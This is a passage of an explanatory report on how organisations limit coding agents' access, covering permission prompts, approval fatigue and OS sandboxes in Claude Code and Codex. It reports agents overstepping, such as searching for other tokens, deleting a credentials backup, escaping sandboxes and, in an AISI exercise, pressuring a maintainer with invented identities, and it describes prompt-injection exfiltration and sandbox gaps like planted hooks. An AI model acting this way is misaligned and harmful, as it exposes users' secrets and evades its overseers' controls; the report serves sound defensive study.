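# Sandboxing, credentials and production access for coding agents inside organisations

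## What a coding agent can reach inside a company

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands on its own. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are among the best known. GitHub's Copilot CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands work similarly. Developers use them to fix bugs, write tests and investigate faults in running systems. Many of these agents run on the developer's laptop under the developer's account, so they start with whatever access the developer has.

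That access worries security staff. A person can ignore bad advice from a chatbot, but an agent with a command line can delete files or send out data itself. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cyber security agencies from five countries argued that the privileges an organisation gives its agents "directly determine the level of risk". Since early 2025, vendors and their customers have been trying to reduce those privileges without making the agents useless.

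### How the agent runs

A coding agent consists of a language model, which usually runs on the vendor's servers and can only take in and produce text, and an ordinary program called the harness, which does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex. The harness combines the developer's request, a description of the available tools and some facts about the machine into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message to the developer, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, which is one action for the harness to carry out, such as running a command or fetching a page. The harness carries out the action, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. A single request from the developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls. *Toward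 Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

The model can act on the machine only through the program, so a company can step in before a command runs. But the contents of any file or web page the agent reads go into the same text as the developer's request. Codex marks messages with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give them, but this is only a hint, and a sentence in a file can still work as an instruction. Pirch and colleagues found the same mixing of trusted and untrusted text in all four agents they examined, which were general-purpose assistants rather than coding agents. They compare it to an operating system that fails to keep its programs apart.

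Developers can also add tools, mostly through MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to an outside tool or data source through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. One server might let the agent search the company's bug reports, and another might let it query a database. Most servers need a credential, meaning an API key, token, password or certificate that gives access to a system. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access without handing over a password. The paper also cites a survey that found 24,008 leaked secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid.

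### One failing test

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a project. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent would likely run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again to check the fix. The test suite is a program, and the agent runs it on a company laptop with all of the developer's rights. The consultant Heaton (2026) writes in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* that the agent "runs as you", and Anthropic's documentation states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

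An agent fixing a failing test needs the project's source code. If it runs under the developer's account without restrictions, it can also access every other project on the disk and anything else the developer has saved there.

Developers often keep API keys and database logins in environment variables, which are named values that the command line passes to each program it starts. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026) points out that every command Codex runs, including a test command, inherits variables from the developer's shell. Moving the work off the laptop does not solve this by itself. Anthropic warns users of its cloud sessions that any command Claude runs can read the variables set there, and tells them not to add credentials.

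Cloud providers' command-line tools usually save keys in files in the developer's home folder. Leaking a key is worse than leaking most files, because whoever copies it can often use it from any other machine until it expires or someone revokes it. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) also mentions the key the agent uses to log in to its own model provider, which is easy to forget and which a hijacked agent could also leak.

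The laptop is also on the company's private network, so the agent can try to connect to internal services that are unreachable from the public internet, such as administration pages and staging databases (test copies of the live ones). An agent in a vendor's cloud can have the same access. Heaton quotes the networking company Tailscale on connecting OpenAI's cloud version of Codex to a customer's private network, or tailnet: "By default, Codex could reach nearly everything in your tailnet."

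Finally, an agent may be able to reach production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. Sometimes it can get in with the developer's own credentials. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes a rule that lets Codex inspect Kubernetes, the software on which many companies run their live services, and read its logs for debugging. The other route is the build pipeline, which automatically tests new code and puts it live. This route is easy to overlook, according to Goel's *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), because even an agent running in a tightly closed container can trigger a pipeline job that has production credentials and permission to deploy.

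Goel, who works at Microsoft, also ran a small test of this with a simple agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and no defences in place. In one scenario, the agent accessed secrets in environment variables in all ten runs. In another, a pipeline script sent secrets out in all ten. Ten runs of staged scenarios cannot show how often this happens at work, but they suggest that an agent can expose secrets through the access it already has, without any software flaw.

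### What can go wrong

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks by source into user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attack. User misuse can be malicious or careless, as when somebody annoyed by a security check tells the agent to get round it. Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox simply to finish a task. A sandbox limits which files, networks and processes an agent's commands can reach. Outside attack includes planted instructions and conventional attacks on the software around the model.

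Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* instead starts from the dangerous action and gives four reasons why an agent might take it: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection or a misaligned model. Compared with the first list, prompt injection is a form of outside attack, and the other three are kinds of model misbehaviour. The second list omits the user who means harm, presumably because the agent is then doing as it was told.

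An overeager agent pursues the right goal but takes steps the user would not have approved. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task. It began searching environment variables and configuration files, without asking, for other tokens that might work.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure this in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They call an action overeager if the request did not explicitly or implicitly authorise it and it either changed something or read from a predefined sensitive location. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agents they tested deleted the backup.

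Over about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of cases, depending on the product and the model inside it. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Removing the part of the prompt that spelled out what the user had consented to raised Claude Code's rate from zero to 17.1% on a matched set of scenarios. Few developers write such a passage. A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), triggered overeager behaviour on 19.51% of its harmless-looking tasks. Both benchmarks deliberately set traps, so their rates don't apply to ordinary work.

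**Honest mistakes** happen when the agent misjudges what an action will touch. For example, it may treat a shared database as a test copy, or a colleague's branch of the code as its own. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent asked to "cancel my job" picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to someone else.

**Prompt injection** is the hiding of instructions in content the agent reads, with the aim of making it act against its user's wishes. Heaton recounts a test in which the security firm Adversa AI had Copilot CLI read a web page the firm had prepared, in a mode where the agent does not stop to ask for permission. The contents of a file of production secrets reached the testers' server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that they had been sent. The result depended on which model was handling the session. One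 carried out the attack in half of the attempts, and two others refused. GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability, saying that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

MCP servers give malicious text more ways to reach the agent, because each one brings in text from a source the company may not control. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes its malware checks but still loads a README file containing malicious instructions into the model's prompt. If the agent follows those instructions, it acts with real credentials that it was given for legitimate work. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that fixed permissions don't help, because they allow the same action whether a developer or a malicious page prompted it.

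**A misaligned model**, in the standard case, pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the auto mode article that it did not see this in practice, but events later in 2026 gave reason to qualify that statement. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the vendors' cyber safeguards, and it could not say how likely such conduct is elsewhere.

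Anthropic then published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during its own tests, which were supposed to be offline. It called the conduct misaligned, citing recklessness and a biased reading of the evidence that the targets were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, and it thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the agent to mount an attack. On that evidence, the misalignment on record looks more like extreme overeagerness than an agent pursuing its own plans.

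### Likelihood and blast radius

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has, which is separate from how likely it is to fail. Suppose two developers give the same agent the same failing test, but one laptop holds a key to a test database and the other holds a key that can delete the production database. The agent may well be equally likely to run a mistaken delete command on either laptop. The mistake would take an afternoon to fix on the first, but could destroy customers' records on the second. Qu and colleagues cite two real cases in which coding agents caused the loss of production data, one in 2025 and one in 2026.

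It also matters whether anyone can reverse the action. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer can undo the edit. Anthropic notes that these copies can't reverse changes to databases, deployments and other remote systems.

Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily made harmful actions less likely, but that the damage an agent could do (its "blast radius") keeps growing as agents become more capable and people give them more access. Stronger models make fewer obvious errors, but they are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to block. Even a low rate of harm adds up over many commands. If, for illustration, one command in 100,000 does harm and a large company's agents run a million commands a week, ten commands a week will be harmful. How much damage those commands do depends on what the agents can reach.

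Companies grant the access anyway because the agent is not much use without it. If it cannot run the tests, it cannot find out whether its fix worked. Cloudflare, which sells network services, describes developers who want the agent on their laptop to check a deployment, query a staging database or read from an internal store. Cloudflare says "the agent is stuck" if these systems are on a private network it cannot enter.

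Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there, and the company says it makes its developers more productive. It argues that as agents take on work that used to need a person or a team, the benefit lost by restricting them grows until it outweighs the risk, provided that something limits the blast radius. In April 2026, however, Anthropic judged the blast radius of its Claude Mythos Preview model too high to ship it.

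Anthropic sells these agents, so it has a stake in the answer. The six government agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, reached a different conclusion. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. A chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organisation's security, could hardly follow that advice strictly and still let an agent debug a live service. Claude Code launched with a compromise in which the agent kept the developer's access but used permission prompts to request the developer's approval before an action ran.

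## Asking the developer before each action (2025)

When Claude Code launched in early 2025, it could read files freely but needed the developer's approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. A shell command is a line of text that tells the operating system to run a program. An agent fixing a failing test could read the source code on its own, but Claude Code would show a permission prompt before running the test suite. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command itself. The developer can approve the command once, approve it and tell Claude Code not to ask again, or refuse. A refusal ends the agent's turn unless the developer adds a comment, in which case the agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and keeps working.

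The harness carries out this check, not the model, so instructions hidden in a web page may change what the agent tries to do but can't remove the permission prompt. A few commands never trigger a prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* mentions simple ones that print text or show a file, and the list has since grown to include searching files and viewing a project's history.

Anthropic had reason to expect this to work because the average Claude Code user is a developer, who can read a shell command, knows what a delete command does and already installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. Anthropic thought such a person could very likely judge what the agent was attempting and how risky it was. It did not assume the same of people using Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, and ran that product's commands inside a virtual machine instead.

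This argument is about what developers are able to do, but they may not still be doing it by the hundredth prompt of the day. Anthropic says approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve, appeared within weeks.

### From one click to a standing rule

Claude Code lets developers and administrators store rules so that it doesn't have to ask about every action. An allow rule lets matching actions run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific. If a company denies all commands for Amazon's cloud, a developer can't make an exception by allowing one that only lists files.

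Rules can come from several settings files, such as a developer's own, one that the project team shares and one from the company. According to Anthropic, Claude Code combines the rules from all of them. Nothing a developer adds can therefore override a company's deny rule, but allow rules from different files also accumulate.

A rule for shell commands is a text pattern in which an asterisk stands for any text. `Bash(git log *)` covers only the commands that show a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` covers everything the git program can do, including publishing code. (Bash is the name of Claude Code's tool for running commands.) When the agent joins several commands into one line, Claude Code checks each one separately. Every command needs permission, and a deny rule applies if any of them matches it.

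Most developers probably create their first rule by answering "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then writes an allow rule to a settings file, and the rule applies in all later sessions anywhere in that repository. Older versions saved the file in the folder where the developer started Claude Code, so the same answer can now cover more of a large repository. Approving a combined command this way can save up to five rules. Approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends. A saved rule contains the command's text, so a key typed into the command can end up in the settings file.

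Some rules allow much more than they appear to. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends out data. Deny rules match a command as the agent usually writes it, but there is often another way to write the same command, and Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, a rule against reading a file doesn't stop a script that opens the file itself.

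The review *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds the same trade-off across products with an "always allow" option. Such options reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface", and developers get no reminder of why they see fewer prompts.

### How often users say yes

Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. The figures may cover different periods and users, so they don't show that people became less careful.

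A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. If, for example, one prompt in 200 concerned a command the developer ought to refuse, a perfectly attentive developer would approve 99.5% of prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve them by reflex.

Its better evidence comes from comparing individual permission requests with Claude Code's plans, which the developer can be asked to approve before editing starts. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, so they are clearly willing to say no. But a plan also gives them more to object to, and they may reject one for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a clumsy design. Measuring how many dangerous commands developers approve requires planting some and counting the approvals. Anthropic later did this with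 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved the dangerous commands.

The prompts themselves are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a project's Python setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. The sample includes only cases that ended badly, so it can't show how often vague prompts lead to harm.

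*Reframing LLM Agent Security* reports that most approval prompts in products on the market show only a raw command on a single line. File edits and plans come with more informative displays, such as a preview of the changed lines or an outline of the steps. This may be another reason users object to plans but approve commands with little scrutiny.

Many users had also written rules to avoid the prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python or Node, which it considers essentially equivalent in practice. It doesn't say whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one,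 and almost half of users had in effect switched off the check on commands. If they are shares of those with a rule, about a quarter of users had done so. Anthropic also says the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Sixty-two percent of users had either run Claude Code in its bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure is a poor measure of risk because it combines developers who once silenced the prompt for a test command with those who work with no prompts.

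The most worrying figure is the 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode. Deny rules still apply in that mode, but Anthropic's documentation tells people to use it only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent can't cause damage. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those sessions ran in one. The figure is harmless if most did, but not if most ran on ordinary laptops without the product's original safeguard.

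Anthropic published these numbers when it announced it was replacing prompts with a second model by default, so it had a motive to make prompts look bad. The counts of settings and sessions still directly record what users did, which surveys don't.

### What developers report about their own approvals

Researchers can use surveys to study which developers approve agents' actions carelessly. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. The team, mostly at North Carolina State University, recruited for five weeks in August and September 2026, first through social media (mainly LinkedIn) and referrals, then through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants could receive six dollars.

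The survey received 583 submissions, and the researchers kept 203. They first removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated, failed an attention check or had similar faults. They then removed 251 that respondents had finished in under 13 minutes, since the survey was designed to take 20 to 30. All of these came from the social media and referral group. After a manual review, they removed seven more, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". Although these steps removed almost two-thirds of the submissions, the main results pointed the same way in both recruitment groups.

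About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these 105 developers, 64 (61%) said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. A developer who reads every changed line may still approve the agent's commands without much thought. A command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving a trace in the code.

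The 61% needs careful reading because it includes anyone who often approved even one of the survey's seven types of action without close review. The shares for single types were much lower, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Approving a familiar command without studying it can also be reasonable. The survey didn't cover stored allow rules, so it misses actions that no longer produce a prompt.

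Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to explain it. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven action types. A survey taken at a single point in time can't show what causes what, but these results are little reason to expect that a training course on agent incidents would fix approval fatigue.

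Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line listings of code changes, less often approved without careful review four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues looked more closely at how people decide. They interviewed 18 software practitioners, half of them working in Sweden, between June and August, and used the interviews to write a survey, which 115 people completed. Eight had never noticed an agent asking for permission, and the other 107 went on to the questions about permissions.

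Of the 107, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeats the point of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

About three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access. 62% would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% would never grant administrator rights on the machine. Focusing on riskier requests is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if the developer can tell from the prompt which requests are dangerous, and a one-line command often doesn't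 show that.

A refusal can be unclear too. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session, and the agent then stopped asking and tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A developer who has clicked "allow" twenty times may have been tired or in a hurry, and a tool that learns from those clicks could make a standing rule out of approvals given without much thought. The "don't ask again" button already carries some of this risk, since a developer may press it mainly to stop the interruptions.

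*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether it helps to have people write their own rules before the work starts. Its 113 participants had no professional software background and supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Salerno and colleagues report that the participants' rules blocked less of this overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants had chosen "ask" for most rules, which returned the decision to them as a prompt, and most of the overreach went ahead because they approved it there. Developers may do better, but they too can easily choose "ask" to put off a decision.

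### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how people's habits change as they get used to Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also stopped the agent more often while it was working. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

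Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. New users approve each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when it goes off track. On this view, people can oversee an agent without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same data less generously, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but even experienced users let about nine in ten turns run uninterrupted.

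The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five reasons Anthropic lists, although some of the corrections may have stopped one. Similarly, 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

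Watching an agent and interrupting it is probably a better way to supervise its work, because someone following the overall direction can spot a bad approach that they would miss while approving one command at a time. But it protects less well against irreversible harm, because an interruption usually comes after at least part of the action, whereas an approval prompt comes before it. In Adversa AI's test of Copilot CLI, the theft never showed on screen, so even an attentive observer would have had nothing to react to.

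Asking before each action also depends on somebody watching. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest Claude Code turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic concedes that this kind of oversight needs users who are technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course, and that it gets harder as commands become more complex and people run several agents at once.

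Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy generally gave more approvals without close review. These developers were neither more nor less likely to use any of the safeguards in the survey, such as restricting what the agent can access. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

Developers can still approve each action in Claude Code by using Manual mode, but by November 2026 it was no longer the built-in default for new interactive sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its first remedy for approval fatigue was a sandbox in which most commands could run without a prompt.

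## Operating system sandboxes around the agent's commands (from 2025)

Permission rules check the text of a command before it runs, so they miss whatever a script does after it starts. A sandbox restricts the program while it runs. The operating system gives the agent's command fewer rights than the developer has and blocks any action that exceeds them. If the developer approves a Python script that unexpectedly deletes files, the script can delete only files the sandbox lets it change.

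Anthropic and OpenAI both offered operating system sandboxes for their coding agents by the end of 2025. Anthropic released one for Claude Code in October. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, November 2025) describes a Codex sandbox that let the agent write only to folders the user had approved and blocked its outgoing network access by default.

### How the operating system confines a command

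To open a file or connect to a server, a program must make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A local sandbox gives the kernel extra rules for one command, and the kernel applies them to every system call the command makes. The rules also cover any program the command starts, which matters because a single test command may start a test runner, several Python processes and a compiler. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer Wiesen writes that "every descendant process stays inside the same boundary".

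On a Mac, both products use Seatbelt, macOS's built-in sandboxing framework. The harness supplies a profile listing what the command may do, and macOS enforces it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex uses a profile that matches the sandbox mode the developer chose.

On Linux, Claude Code and current versions of Codex use bubblewrap, an open-source tool that gives a command its own restricted view of the disk and needs no administrator rights. Codex first makes the whole disk read-only in that view, then makes the project folder writable, and finally makes a few protected folders inside it read-only again.

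Codex's Linux sandbox originally relied on Landlock, a kernel feature that lets an ordinary program limit itself and its child processes to certain folders. Landlock makes it easy to grant access to a folder but hard to make exceptions for something inside it. By May 2026 Codex had switched to bubblewrap, and OpenAI's *Permissions* lists Landlock only as a fallback for machines where bubblewrap doesn't fully work. Codex also uses seccomp, another kernel feature, which can block chosen system calls.

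By default, commands in both products can read almost the whole disk but can write only to the project folder, temporary folders and any folders the developer adds. Anthropic warns that the readable files include saved credentials. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so the developer or the company must name each one it wants to hide.

Some files inside the project need protection too. Claude Code loads settings, MCP server definitions and hooks from files in the project. Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as after each edit. A sandboxed command that could change these files could add a hook that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox blocks writes to them. Codex keeps the project's `.codex`, `.agents` and `.git` folders read-only. Because `.git` holds the project's history, committing in Codex requires going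 outside the sandbox.

### Limiting the network

Claude Code's sandbox gives a command no direct route to the network. On Linux, the command runs in a private network with no outside connection. On a Mac, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to a proxy, a small program running outside the sandbox on the same machine. The proxy checks the requested host's name against an egress allowlist, the list of network destinations the agent's commands may contact. The list starts empty. When a command requests a new host, Claude Code asks the developer, who can allow the host for the session or permanently.

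Anthropic argues that file and network limits each fail without the other. Suppose hidden instructions in a web page have taken over the agent. If only file access is limited, a command could read the developer's SSH keys, which give access to servers, and send them to the attacker. If only network access is limited, a command could change a file that another program later runs with the developer's full rights, such as the startup script for new terminal windows, and that program could then connect anywhere.

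The argument about keys is especially strong here because both products leave nearly every file readable by default. Only the network limit can then stop a saved key from leaking.

How well that limit works depends on the allowlist. By default, the proxy checks the host name but not the contents of encrypted traffic. If a company approves a site where anyone can open an account, such as github.com, the proxy can't distinguish a normal upload from data theft. Anthropic makes customers responsible for approving only trusted hosts, and suggests that those who need stronger guarantees use a separate proxy that decrypts traffic.

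### What happens when a test oversteps

Suppose a developer uses Claude Code in Manual mode but has turned on the sandbox with its auto-allow option, so sandboxed commands run without a prompt. The agent runs the project's test suite, and one test tries to save a file in the developer's home folder and then contact an unapproved server.

Claude Code compares the command with its permission rules. No deny rule matches, so the test suite starts inside the sandbox without any check of what the tests contain.

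The tests read the source code and write temporary files, but the write to the home folder fails without the developer seeing a prompt. On a Mac, the kernel blocks it because the Seatbelt profile doesn't list that folder as writable. On Linux, bubblewrap mounts the folder read-only, so the write gives the same error as it would on a read-only disk.

If the test connects through the proxy, as common download and package tools do, the proxy holds the connection because the host isn't on the allowlist, and Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow it. If the test tries to connect directly, the operating system stops it and the developer isn't asked. On a Mac, Seatbelt blocks the connection, and on Linux, the command's private network has no route out.

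The errors go back to the model with the rest of the test output. The model may then try to rerun the whole command outside the sandbox, a feature meant for tools that don't work inside it. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows the developer a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed, and the developer decides whether to run it.

According to Anthropic, however, no prompt appears if an allow rule matches the command. A broad rule that a developer wrote to stop the prompts can therefore let a command run outside the sandbox unnoticed.

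In bypass mode, Claude Code runs the retry outside the sandbox without asking and lets sandboxed commands contact unapproved hosts. A developer or company can prevent both by turning off unsandboxed retries and locking the allowlist, but neither setting is the default.

In Codex, the operating system stops the write in the same way, and the connection fails because commands have no network access at all. Codex can then ask the developer to approve running the command with wider access.

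### How Claude Code and Codex differ

The table compares the two products' sandboxes on a developer's own machine, based on Anthropic's description from the second half of 2026 and OpenAI's from June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at installation | Off until someone turns it on | On |
| Network access at the start | Empty allowlist, with a prompt for each new host | None |
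| After the developer turns on the network | Not applicable, because approval is per host | Any host, unless the developer also turns on a filtering proxy |
| Sandbox can't start | Commands run without it by default | Codex uses a fallback or refuses to run the command |
| Windows without a Linux layer | No sandbox | Its own Windows sandbox |

Codex has separate settings for the sandbox boundary and for approval prompts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three sandbox modes. In `read-only` mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write` mode, it can edit the project and run routine commands there. The third mode, `danger-full-access`, removes the limits on files and the network.

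The approval policy determines when Codex stops to request permission. Under `untrusted`, it requests permission before running any command outside a trusted set; under `on-request`, only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox; and under `never`, not at all.

This separation lets a developer who is tired of prompts turn them off and keep the sandbox. With `workspace-write` and `never`, Codex works without asking for approval, and anything outside the sandbox fails. Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for projects under version control and `read-only` for other folders, presumably because bad edits are harder to undo there.

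Codex's network switch is cruder than Claude Code's allowlist. A developer who turns it on to download one package lets the agent's commands connect to any destination, unless the developer has also set up the proxy and its domain rules.

The products also differ in what they do when the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux machine lacks bubblewrap. Claude Code runs the commands without a sandbox, although its permission rules still apply. A setting called `failIfUnavailable` makes it exit instead. Codex on a Mac refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy. On Linux, it warns the developer that bubblewrap is missing and tries a bundled substitute. The command-line tool from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, refuses to start.

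By default, Claude Code lets people keep working on machines that can't run the sandbox, but a developer may then believe that the sandbox is on when it isn't. Anthropic publishes a short list of harmless commands that a developer can have Claude run to check. A company that relies on the sandbox is better off having Claude Code refuse to start when the sandbox can't run.

### Building a sandbox for Windows

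When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox for Windows, so Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Windows had no equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap, and Wiesen explains why three existing features weren't suitable.

AppContainer is a strong sandbox for apps whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may run any tool a developer has installed. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, couldn't work directly on the developer's real files and isn't available in the Home edition. The third feature, integrity levels, would have meant marking the project folder as less trusted, which would have let any other low-trust program on the machine write to it.

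OpenAI's first version of the sandbox created an artificial Windows identity and gave it write access to the project folder. Windows allowed a write only if both the developer and this identity had permission. This approach limited file changes well and needed no administrator rights.

The network limit was much weaker. Codex set environment variables that sent ordinary tools' traffic to a dead address, but a program could ignore the variables and connect directly. Wiesen called this control "advisory" and considered it too risky.

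Windows Firewall could enforce a block, but its rules couldn't target the agent's commands while they ran under the developer's account. In the second version, Codex runs the commands under separate Windows accounts that it creates, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from one of those accounts. An administrator has to approve the setup once. InfoQ (2026) reported on the redesign in June.

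Companies often block those changes on their laptops. OpenAI's *Windows* lists the common obstacles, including bans on creating local accounts or changing firewall rules. When the changes are blocked, Codex falls back to the first version, with its weaker network limit, and notifies the user. A company with many Windows machines therefore needs to check which version its developers have.

In May 2026 Anthropic said it planned native Windows support for Claude Code's sandbox. In its November documentation, Anthropic still directs Windows users to WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, or to a container or virtual machine.

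### What stays outside the boundary

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the rest of the agent. The built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow permission rules instead. Hiding a credentials file from sandboxed commands therefore doesn't hide it from the built-in Read tool, and the sandbox's network allowlist doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages. According to Anthropic, hooks and local MCP servers run with the developer's full access.

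Codex has a similar gap. Its permission settings govern local commands, while OpenAI provides separate controls for MCP servers, app connections and browser control. The omission of MCP servers matters in both products because these servers often hold credentials.

A developer can close most of this gap in Claude Code by running the whole program in a sandbox. Anthropic publishes the software behind its command sandbox as a separate tool, the sandbox runtime, which was still a beta preview in November 2026. If the developer starts Claude Code through it, Seatbelt or bubblewrap also confines the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. Anthropic says the command sandbox alone isn't enough for unattended work, and recommends the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine for any session that runs without permission prompts.

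But the larger boundary needs more openings, because the developer must let Claude Code contact the model provider and write to its own configuration folders. A hijacked session could use that write access to plant a hook that runs outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code starts normally. The runtime blocks some of these writes, and the developer must block the rest.

On Linux, the runtime lists the files to protect only once, at launch. The list doesn't cover a repository that the agent downloads later, so Anthropic advises people to review what an unattended session created. Neither kind of sandbox changes what Claude Code sends to the model provider.

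### Fewer prompts, more configuration

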